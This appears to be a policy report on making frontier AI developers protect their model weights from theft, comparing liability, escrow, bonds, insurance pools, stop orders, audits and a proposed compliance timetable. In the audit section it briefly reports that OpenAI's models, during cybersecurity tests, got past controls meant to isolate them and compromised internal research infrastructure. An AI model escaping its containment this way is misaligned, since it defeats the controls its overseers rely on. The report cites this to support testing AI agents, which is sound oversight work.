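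American nuclear operators already face something close to strict liability. They must accept responsibility for all nuclear damage to the public, and after a severe release they have to give up most of their legal defences. People living near a damaged reactor know where the radiation came from, but the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, let alone that someone stole it. If victims of stolen weights could prove the connection only one time in four, the best security budget under strict liability would fall to $235 million even for the richest developer.

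Some of the harm also has no obvious claimant. If a foreign military gained an advantage from a stolen model, there might be nobody who could show a loss that a court could measure. Liability would also give managers a reason not to look for thefts, as a large fine for theft would.

### Making developers hold assets

A regulator could require a developer to hold a minimum amount of assets before it trains a frontier model, so that it is able to pay for harm it causes. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that such a rule can help by keeping out the firms with the least to lose. But it also keeps out some firms whose work is worth more than the harm they are likely to cause, so he finds that the best requirement is always lower than the full possible harm.

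Kim and Koh's *Judgment-Proof Individuals When Harm Is Endogenous* reaches a stricter conclusion. Shavell assumed that precautions change the probability of an accident. Kim and Koh find that when precautions change the size of the harm instead, it can be best to ban firms that couldn't pay for it. A developer can influence both the probability and the size of the harm. Better storage makes a theft less likely, while removing dangerous biological knowledge from a model might limit the damage a thief could do with it.

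A minimum asset requirement large enough to matter here would favour the richest companies. If developers had to hold $50 billion, Google could easily comply, but a careful newcomer could not start. The requirement also wouldn't directly give Google a reason to improve its security, because Google already has that much to lose.

### Money in escrow

An escrow account comes closer to replicating the add-on's effect at Medibank. The developer deposits money with a bank, which returns it in stages as inspectors confirm that each repair is complete. Construction clients similarly hold back part of a builder's fee until the builder has fixed the defects.

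With the 6-point funding gap used for the banks, $2 billion in escrow costs:

$2 billion × 6% = $120 million a year

That is about $329,000 a day. Delaying its security work for a year would save the developer in the example about $19 million, so the escrow gives it a strong reason to start now. An account of a little over $300 million would be enough to cancel that saving. After two years, the $2 billion escrow would have cost the developer $240 million, slightly more than the $234 million it would save by never doing the work.

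If the developer had five repairs to make, the bank could return $400 million after each one, cutting the yearly cost by $24 million. The regulator should probably save a larger share for the hardest repairs, so that the developer doesn't finish the easy ones and keep paying the remaining yearly cost instead of making the rest.

Escrow affects some developers much more than others. Alphabet, which owns Google, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, so $120 million is roughly what it earned in ten and a half hours. If a younger company's investors want a 20% return and the escrow account pays 4%, the company would lose 16% of $2 billion, or $320 million, a year. It might also have needed the $2 billion for computing power or for the security work itself. A regulator could set a different amount for each firm, as APRA did, but it would have to justify each figure.

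A regulator would also need the legal power to demand the money. It could get that power from a new statute, or a developer could agree to an escrow when settling a case. But the money would compensate victims only if the agreement gave them a claim on it.

### Bonds

Coal companies in the United States must post a bond before they start a surface mine. The bond, often issued by a specialist insurer called a surety, guarantees that the land will be restored even if the company goes bankrupt. Regulators can release up to 60% of it after the company has refilled and regraded the pit, and they keep some of the rest until plants have grown back, which takes years.

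A bond is usually cheaper for the firm than escrow because the firm pays the surety a fee and keeps most of its money. At an annual fee of 2%, for instance, a $2 billion bond would cost $40 million a year. The surety also has a reason to examine the firm, since it must pay if the firm doesn't finish the work.

Regulators have often set bonds too low. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office reported that bonds for oil and gas wells on federal land averaged about $2,100 per well, while cleaning up a well typically cost between $20,000 and $145,000. The government set the minimum bond for a lease at $10,000 in 1960 and didn't raise it until 2024. A company has a reason to walk away if the clean-up would cost more than forfeiting the bond. Some states also let large coal companies guarantee their own clean-up without a surety, and several of the largest then went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016.

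For AI developers, a bond would be better suited to covering the cost of the repair programme than the harm from a theft. Engineers can estimate the cost of building isolated storage, as they can the cost of filling a mining pit, but nobody can estimate the harm a thief might do with the weights in the same way. A surety asked to guarantee $45 billion would probably refuse.

### A shared pool for nuclear accidents

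Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when private companies didn't want to build reactors because one accident could ruin them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited their liability and required them to arrange in advance to pay for accidents up to that limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains how the layers of coverage work.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount for one accident |
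|---|---|---|
| First | The insurer of the plant where the accident happened | Up to $500 million |
| Second | All 95 reactors in the pool, in equal shares | Up to $158 million each, or about $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same reactors | Up to 5% more, for a total of about $16.3 billion |
| Anything more | Congress decides | No set amount |

The reactors' owners pay into the second layer only after an accident has used up the first. They pay no more than $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so victims of a very large accident might wait nearly seven years for the last of the money. The first layer is cheap. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025. (The NRC, or Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also licenses and inspects the plants, so insurance is only one of the pressures on them.)

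The largest test was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and paid about $71 million in total for claims and legal costs. No American accident has reached the second layer, but a much worse one could exhaust it. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, and the Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar American accident, with three reactors failing at one site, would be $47.8 billion. Critics call the scheme a subsidy because the owners don't pay for damage above the limit.

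A pool of frontier developers would be small. If five developers each paid as much as a reactor owner pays with the surcharge, they would raise about $830 million, less than 2% of the $45 billion external loss in the invented example. To cover the whole loss, each would have to pay $9 billion. One group of hackers might also steal from two developers in the same year, while accidents at different reactor plants are usually unrelated.

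Pooling also weakens the incentive to be careful. If each of five developers paid a fifth of the external loss, whichever developer's weights were stolen, the developer in the example would lose $14 billion from a theft of its own weights, and its best budget would be $215 million. Under full liability, its best budget would be $450 million, as long as it could pay for the whole loss. But pooling would give each developer a strong interest in the others' security, and it might insist on inspecting it. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants, though they were probably less worried about payments to the pool than about another accident ending their industry.

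Some AI industry officials want the government to cover part of the liability, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. A government guarantee would help compensate victims. But if it came with a low limit on what developers pay, taxpayers would bear much of the losses to third parties, and developers would have little more reason to prevent those losses than they do now.

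### Insurance that developers choose to buy

Insurers can improve security if they charge careless customers more. Shavell gives the example of someone with $100,000 in assets who might cause $1 million of harm. Without insurance, reducing the chance of harm by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $100 to that person. With $500,000 of cover, it is worth $500, because the premium falls. This works only if the insurer can see how careful the customer is. If it can't, customers pay the same premium however careful they are, and have less reason to be careful than they would without insurance.

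Cyber insurers have had mixed success at checking their customers' security. After ransomware losses rose around 2020, many began to require multifactor authentication and other basic protections, which probably pushed some firms to install them. But insurers often relied on forms that customers filled in themselves. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel an electronics manufacturer's policy, saying that the manufacturer had wrongly claimed to protect its servers with multifactor authentication and that Travelers had learned this only after a ransomware attack. One case can't show how often customers get these forms wrong, but the Pentagon found the same weakness in self-attestation.

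Insurers that specialise in AI seem to look more closely. Hindustan Times reports that they often run simulations to estimate a model's error rate before agreeing to cover it, which amounts to an informal audit. They would need different tests to insure against the theft of weights, because a model's error rate doesn't measure how well its developer protects them.

The cover available is tiny compared with the possible harm. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the newspaper that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Suppose a developer bought $50 million of cover against theft from an insurer that could judge its security perfectly. Cutting the chance of a theft from 3.2% to 1% would cost $342 million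 in the example, but would lower the premium by only about $1.1 million.

Anthropic told investors much the same before its stock market listing. It warned in its filing that a catastrophe might be too large for any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," to cover (quoted in National Law Review, *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). Insurance also did not cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

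Ordinary business insurance may be covering less AI risk. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, has produced three exclusions for generative AI, the broadest of which removes cover for injuries and property damage it causes. Insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states by the middle of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The insurer Berkley has written a wider exclusion, meant for policies that protect directors and professionals, that applies to the development of AI as well as its use.

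An insurer that files an exclusion may never use it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expects rapid adoption of AI exclusions, but that some insurers may charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). Cyber insurance developed in a similar way, with exclusions first and specialised policies later.

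Some of the new insurance policies cover only a listed model used for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law, so they would be unlikely to pay for harm a criminal caused with a stolen copy. Ordinary American policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but Congress had first created another source of money for the victims.

### Investors, lenders and cloud providers

A developer's business partners could demand better security in return for money or computing power. Card companies did this by requiring shops that take cards to follow the payment card industry's standard. A lender could ask for a yearly test by outside hackers and raise the interest rate if the developer failed it.

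Cloud providers are especially well placed because some of the weights are stored on their machines. They could limit how fast data leaves those machines, which is one of the protections in SL4, and they would notice if the developer asked them to remove the limit.

Investors, though, mostly share the developer's view of the risk. In the example, an investor who cared only about returns would want the developer to spend $108 million on security, the same amount its managers would choose. Investors may also lack the bargaining power to make demands. Bloomberg Law cites reports that orders for Anthropic's shares were about six times what the company could fill, so it could easily have replaced an investor who set unwelcome conditions.

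Lawmakers could make lenders or parent companies share the developer's liability. Shavell thinks they would then insist on better precautions, provided they could observe them. Shared liability would also let victims claim the parent's assets, which matters if a rich company keeps its AI business in a separate subsidiary. But a lender might charge more or refuse to lend, and Shavell cites research suggesting that firms exposed to this liability may reduce their own capital to limit what they could lose.

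A cloud provider has another reason to be lenient with a developer. Amazon and Google both sell computing power to Anthropic and have invested in it. If they cut it off, they would lose a large customer and reduce the value of their stakes in it.

### Government contracts

A government can refuse to buy from a developer with weak security, and the Pentagon already makes some contractors obtain a security certificate. The government can refuse quickly and doesn't need to prove that a theft occurred.

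Government agencies provide less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, which relays a Reuters report on the company's prospectus. For a developer with $30 billion in sales, 1% is $300 million a year. If the developer kept half of that after its costs, losing it would cost slightly more each year than keeping $2 billion in escrow. The developer could also lose commercial customers if they took the government's decision to stop buying as a warning, a risk Anthropic mentioned to investors.

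Anthropic's dispute with the government suggests that a developer may accept losing government contracts. In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute arose because Anthropic insisted on safeguards against the military using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A developer that cares strongly about the speed of its research might likewise give up a small share of its sales to avoid slowing down. The dispute also shows that officials can use this kind of pressure for reasons unrelated to security, which makes it harder for a developer to know what it must do to keep its contracts.

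### Stop orders

A regulator could also forbid a developer from releasing, or even training, its next model until it had finished the required security work. Suppose the new model would add $10 billion a year in sales and the developer would keep half of that after running costs. Each day of delay would cost about $13.7 million, so nine days would cost more than holding the $2 billion escrow for a year. Some customers would buy later, but many might not wait, because competitors release new models every few months.

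The interruption of two Anthropic models in June 2026 gives an idea of the revenue at stake, although it did not involve stolen weights. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by turning both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks, and the government lifted the order on 30 June, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, 19 days after the order.

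If a developer with $30 billion in yearly revenue earned a fifth of it from the models it had to withdraw, it would lose about $312 million in sales over 19 days. That is more than the $2 billion escrow costs in two and a half years. Anthropic may have lost much less, because it had launched both models only that week and customers could switch to its other models.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the order also affected customers, who discovered without warning that the government could switch off a supplier they depended on. She criticises officials for acting without published criteria, and proposes fixed time limits, written reasons and a right of appeal for government reviews of new models. She also notes that the review programme created by a June 2026 executive order is voluntary, because the president can't use an executive order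 to set up a licensing system that Congress hasn't authorised. Export controls still gave the government a way to stop Anthropic, but they weren't designed to penalise developers for storing model weights insecurely.

Withdrawing a model from customers also leaves its weights where they were. Halting new training fits the problem better, because it stops the developer from creating more valuable weights before it can protect them, and existing customers keep the models they have. Developers can survive some delay. *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) reported in November that Anthropic had put off training its next model and was asking for mandatory checks.

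The halt would have to end when the security work did, or the developer would have no reason to hurry. But if the regulator's inspectors took three months to confirm a finished repair, the developer in the example would lose about $1.25 billion while it waited, more than ten times the yearly cost of the escrow. Officials who knew this might approve the work too easily or never order a halt, especially if a Chinese competitor was close behind.

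## How could audits, deadlines and penalties be combined for frontier developers?

Current laws mostly let developers choose how secure to be and by when. Mitch and colleagues drew on seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power and health care, to sketch four other ways of governing AI developers. Three have binding rules, and the fourth relies on cooperation.

### Four ways to run a security regime

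Under the strictest option, Congress would require developers of high-risk models to meet security standards and create an institute in the Commerce Department to enforce them. Each developer would register its models and submit a security plan. The institute would sort the models into tiers by risk, inspect the developer and send its own testers to try to break in.

The second option extends FedRAMP, the cloud approval programme, to AI developers that want to sell to federal agencies. In the third, developers form a consortium that writes common rules and certifies the members that follow them. The fourth has no common rules, but the government shares intelligence, helps write standards, and lets developers use its penetration testers and staff vetting.

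| Approach | Who it covers | Checks | Sanctions | RAND's rating: security / compliance / burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | Every developer whose models pass a threshold of training compute | Audits, inspections, quarterly risk reports, government break-in tests, whistleblowers | Corrective plans, graduated penalties, suspension of operations, public disclosure | High / high / high |
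| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that sell to federal agencies | Incident reports, vulnerability scans, periodic outside audits | Corrective plans, loss of authorisation | Medium / medium / medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that join | Incident reports, vulnerability scans, periodic outside audits | Corrective plans, loss of the certificate, public disclosure | Medium-low / medium-low / low |
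| Voluntary cooperation | Developers that take part | None required | None | Low / low / low |

These ratings are judgments, and the "high" for compliance under government standards looks optimistic. HIPAA is also compulsory, yet most of the audited hospitals and insurers fell short of its requirements. Mitch and colleagues also found that regulators use sanctions sparingly and usually let a firm fix the problem first, which is sensible if someone later checks that the firm has fixed it.

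The weaker options depend on how much a developer wants what they offer. Some firms give up classified government work because the security rules are too burdensome, and Anthropic, for example, earns very little from federal agencies. Industry certification relies on reputation, which Mitch and colleagues think matters most where customers need to trust a company, but customers have little reason to care about stolen weights. However, engineers may follow rules more willingly if they helped write them.

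Congress can adopt more than one of these options. A compulsory standard would work better with the help described in the fourth, because developers can't defend against attacks that only intelligence agencies know about.

The bill in Congress closest to the first option is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. It would allow civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) from Trahan's office. The largest developers would have to hire a government-licensed outside organisation to continuously assess how well they control catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations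 are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

The bill will probably change a great deal before a vote. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Trahan was reworking it in November and might go ahead without Obernolte. Senators have separately discussed letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products (Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026), but President Trump suggested he wouldn't sign new rules for AI. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus yet on what a final law should contain.

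### What an auditor could test

Outsiders cannot reliably judge whether developers' security claims are true, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a report by researchers from more than twenty organisations. Auditors also need a more specific standard to check against than "adequate" security.

The list of SL3 controls that RAND published in August 2026 would serve for this. It adapts 262 controls from a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue to block 31 routes that organised criminals or insiders could feasibly use to reach the weights. RAND designed the list so that a developer could work through it step by step in six to 12 months.

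Another RAND list includes such controls as encrypting the weights and limiting access by role. An auditor could ask for the names of everyone with access, compare them with the staff list, and check whether the account of an engineer who left last month still works.

Because there are so few frontier developers, auditors could check all 262 controls over the course of a year. A random sample can show whether a developer is generally careless, but not that the weights are safe, because a thief may need only one gap. If 13 controls, about 5%, are missing, an auditor who checks 60 at random has a 97% chance of finding at least one of the gaps. If only one is missing, the chance is 23%.

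Auditors could also test the whole system at once by planting a dummy file as large as the weights and trying to copy it out. The test should include the developer's own AI agents. OpenAI admits in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that during cybersecurity tests, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure. An access list that names only people would not cover AI agents. OpenAI also asks governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control, so at least one large developer accepts mandatory security in principle.

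### Why SL4 and SL5 take longer

A developer can probably do most of the SL3 work in its existing buildings by changing software, permissions and habits, but it may need different buildings for SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for AI data centres. The target in its web edition is to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its 43 controls focus on facilities, hardware and staff, because developers have to plan these years ahead. A developer that finishes a data centre before thinking about SL5 may have to rebuild parts of it.

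A private company can't do all the work of securing model weights itself. Intelligence agencies keep much of what they know about foreign hackers secret, and a company can't run government background checks on its own staff.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to develop the hardware, software, facilities and staff security needed for that level, so that the government and industry have the option of using it if they come to need it. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends starting with a small trial of serving a model under advanced protection, to find out whether it works and what it costs. It also recommends that the National Security Agency offer threat detection to the data centres that hold frontier weights.

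Fining developers today for not meeting SL5 would punish them for not buying technology that may not exist. But a regulator could reasonably fine them for not starting work towards SL5, because it can check whether they have chosen a site or ordered hardware.

### Examiners who stay

An annual audit gives a developer time to tidy up beforehand. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, would instead place federal examiners permanently inside the companies that build the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models and would test whether safeguards protect each model from theft and misuse. The framework compares them to supervisors at large banks and to Pentagon staff who work inside weapons factories.

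Government experts would first write a scale of hazard levels for models, with stronger safeguards required at each higher level, and publish it within six months. The Energy Department classifies nuclear facilities in a similar way.

*The Frontier Scenario*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes daily life under such a system at a fictional company, Unicorn AI. A team of 10 to 12 examiners works alongside the staff. Because they are always there, they notice when a safety evaluation that used to take six weeks takes two. Examiners monitoring weight security could similarly notice that a hundred extra people had received access to the weights just before a product launch.

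The scenario's deadlines would also suit security, though it is about dangerous behaviour by models and theft isn't among its five areas of risk. Unicorn has 60 days to file its safety framework and must give 45 days' notice before using a new model internally. Government testers then have 30 days to evaluate the model. If they disagree with the company, it has seven days to submit a plan for fixing the problem and can't use the model in the meantime.

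*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* is vaguer about what happens when a developer ignores the framework's examiners. Its section on consequences deals mainly with military AI, and it penalizes companies for harm that results when they conceal or recklessly disregard a risk. An examiner who found badly stored weights at a commercial company would need some other way to get the company to move them before they were stolen.

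Placing supervisors inside a company isn't enough by itself either. The Federal Reserve does this at the largest banks, yet Citigroup has spent years fixing its problems.

### Companies or models?

RAND's compulsory option would cover developers of models above a threshold of training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate whole companies seems better suited to security. A developer's models often share storage, administrators and suppliers, so one stolen password could expose several at once. Half-trained models are also worth stealing, and a rule that applied only after the developer finished or released a model would not cover them.

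A company can also work out in advance whether a spending rule applies to it. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's scenario, Unicorn's lawyers and engineers can tell from its training budget and planned computing power, without waiting for an official to decide how dangerous the model is.

The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to report incidents. Heavier duties depend on the company's revenue and its AI development spending over three years. The revenue and spending thresholds are $50 million and $1 billion for "large" developers, and $5 billion and $10 billion for "very large" ones, of which the post counts roughly five. The post welcomes the spending test because an earlier draft, like the state laws, missed rich developers with no sales.

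A threshold based on company size can miss a small firm that builds a dangerous model cheaply, as well as hosting companies such as Fireworks. A regulator could deal with hosts by making the developer responsible for every copy of its model, wherever it is. The regulator could then assign examiners based on the company's size and set security requirements based on the model's hazard level.

### An illustrative timetable

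The timetable below shows one way audits, deadlines and penalties could be combined. The SL3 dates use RAND's estimate of six to 12 months, and the SL4 date is a guess. If the law took effect in July 2027, month 30 would fall at the end of 2029, the later of the two target years for SL5.

| Month | Work due | Check | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The developer lists every copy of its weights and names an executive for each repair | Resident examiners compare the list with storage and network records | $200,000 a day until they accept it |
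| 6 | The developer blocks the easiest attack routes and submits site and hardware plans for SL4 and SL5 | Examiners inspect each control and read the supplier contracts | $200,000 a day |
| 6 | The government publishes its hazard levels | Auditors report to Congress | Developers' SL4 and SL5 deadlines move back by the length of the delay |
| 12 | The developer finishes all 262 SL3 controls | Testers chosen by the regulator try to copy out a dummy file | $200,000 a day, and no new frontier training run until the developer passes |
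| 24 | The developer moves its most dangerous models to SL4 | Government testers attack with the methods of state hackers | No training of more dangerous models |
| 30 | The developer opens its first SL5 site for testing | Security agencies try to break in | No fine, but the limit on training stays and the regulator sets a new date |

The daily fine is based on the earlier invented example, in which the larger security budget leaves the developer $234 million worse off. A fine of $200,000 a day adds up to $73 million a year. Even if the developer expects the regulator to give up after five years, the fines are worth about $291 million in today's money, so complying is cheaper.

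That conclusion changes if security slows research so much that every dollar spent on it also costs two dollars in lost research time. The larger budget would then leave the developer about $1 billion worse off, and the fine would have to be nearly $700,000 a day to have the same effect over five years, which is still below the FRONTIER Act's maximum for one violation.

The ban on new training is much harsher. In the earlier example, a delayed model cost its developer $13.7 million a day. The testers should therefore have a deadline too, such as the 30 days in the Unicorn scenario, and the developer could start training if the testers missed it. This would sometimes let an insecure developer start training, but without a deadline, a shortage of testers could stop research for months.

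A regulator could also tie the release of money from escrow to these checks. It could promise not to fine a developer for a theft of its weights if the developer was on schedule when the theft happened and reported it promptly. Without that promise, the developer would have a reason not to look for thefts.

### Would developers just tick boxes?

Mitch and colleagues warn that overly burdensome rules can lead to fatigue and superficial compliance, and some developers might respond this way to documenting 262 controls. One remedy is to judge results, as the chemical plant programme did. The dummy-file test does this, since a developer can't pass it with paperwork. But a test covers only the attacks that the testers think of, so the list of controls is still useful for catching mundane gaps that nobody tries to exploit.

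### Small firms and foreign rivals

Mitch and colleagues report that many small firms, especially start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, told earlier researchers that security rules kept them out of defence contracting. The usual solution is to exempt small firms, as the FRONTIER Act's thresholds do, but this works less well for mid-sized firms. The $450 million security budget in the example is 4.5% of the $10 billion threshold for a very large developer, but 45% of the $1 billion threshold for a large one.

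Lighter rules for a smaller company would make sense if its models were less dangerous. If they are just as dangerous, a thief would target that company instead of better-protected ones. The company could meet a strict rule by renting space in someone else's secure data centre. If none is available, the rule would keep it from training such models, which would benefit its larger competitors.

The objection that security requirements would erode the American lead over China is harder to answer than supporters of regulation sometimes suggest. IAPS puts Chinese AI roughly seven to eight months behind the American frontier. Suppose a theft would wipe out a lead of seven and a half months, and the security programme delays American developers by one month. Considering the lead alone, that delay is justified only if the programme cuts the chance of theft by more than 13 percentage points. In the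 invented example, it cuts the chance by about two points, which preserves an expected five days or so of lead.

The result changes if theft by a state is much more likely than the example assumes, as it may be for a developer that has only reached SL3. Cutting the chance of theft from 50% to 20% would save more than two months of the lead on average. The calculation also leaves out the harm a stolen model could do to others. Still, it is a good reason to begin with protections that hardly slow researchers and to test disruptive ones on a small scale first.

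### Who pays the auditor, and who reads the report?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would hire their own assessors. This would create the same conflict of interest that the card industry's scanning companies have, although the government could revoke the assessors' licences. A regulator could instead assign the assessors and pay them from a fee on every developer. Federal examiners working at a developer's offices don't depend on the developer for their pay, but after years there they may come to share its views. Moving them between companies would help, but they would lose some of the knowledge that makes resident examiners useful.

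A report listing a developer's unfixed security weaknesses would be very valuable to a thief, and an agency that collected such reports from five developers would be an even better target. A federal regulator could leave the technical findings on the developer's premises, as Illinois allows for unredacted frameworks, and store only the result of each check and the date of the next one. The public could see whether the developer had passed, perhaps after a delay to give it time to fix the weaknesses.

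Examiners are also new insiders, so they need vetting and limited access. They can check how a developer stores its weights without being able to copy them. Government scientists who study what a model can do need much deeper access, which is safer to give on the developer's premises.

### Are there enough inspectors?

The staffing and cost would be small by the standards of other industries. Teams of ten to 12 examiners at each of five developers would require 50 to 60 people, about as many as once handled all HIPAA investigations. If each examiner cost $500,000 a year, 60 would cost $30 million a year, or $6 million per developer.

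Finding qualified testers is harder than paying for them. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's scenario, a national laboratory has special powers over hiring and pay, and its specialists test every company in turn. A single team of skilled attackers could test the security of each company's weights in the same way. But the timetable above has all five developers take the SL3 test in month 12. If one team needed a month for each, the last developer would not start its test until month 16, so the regulator would need either more teams or staggered deadlines.
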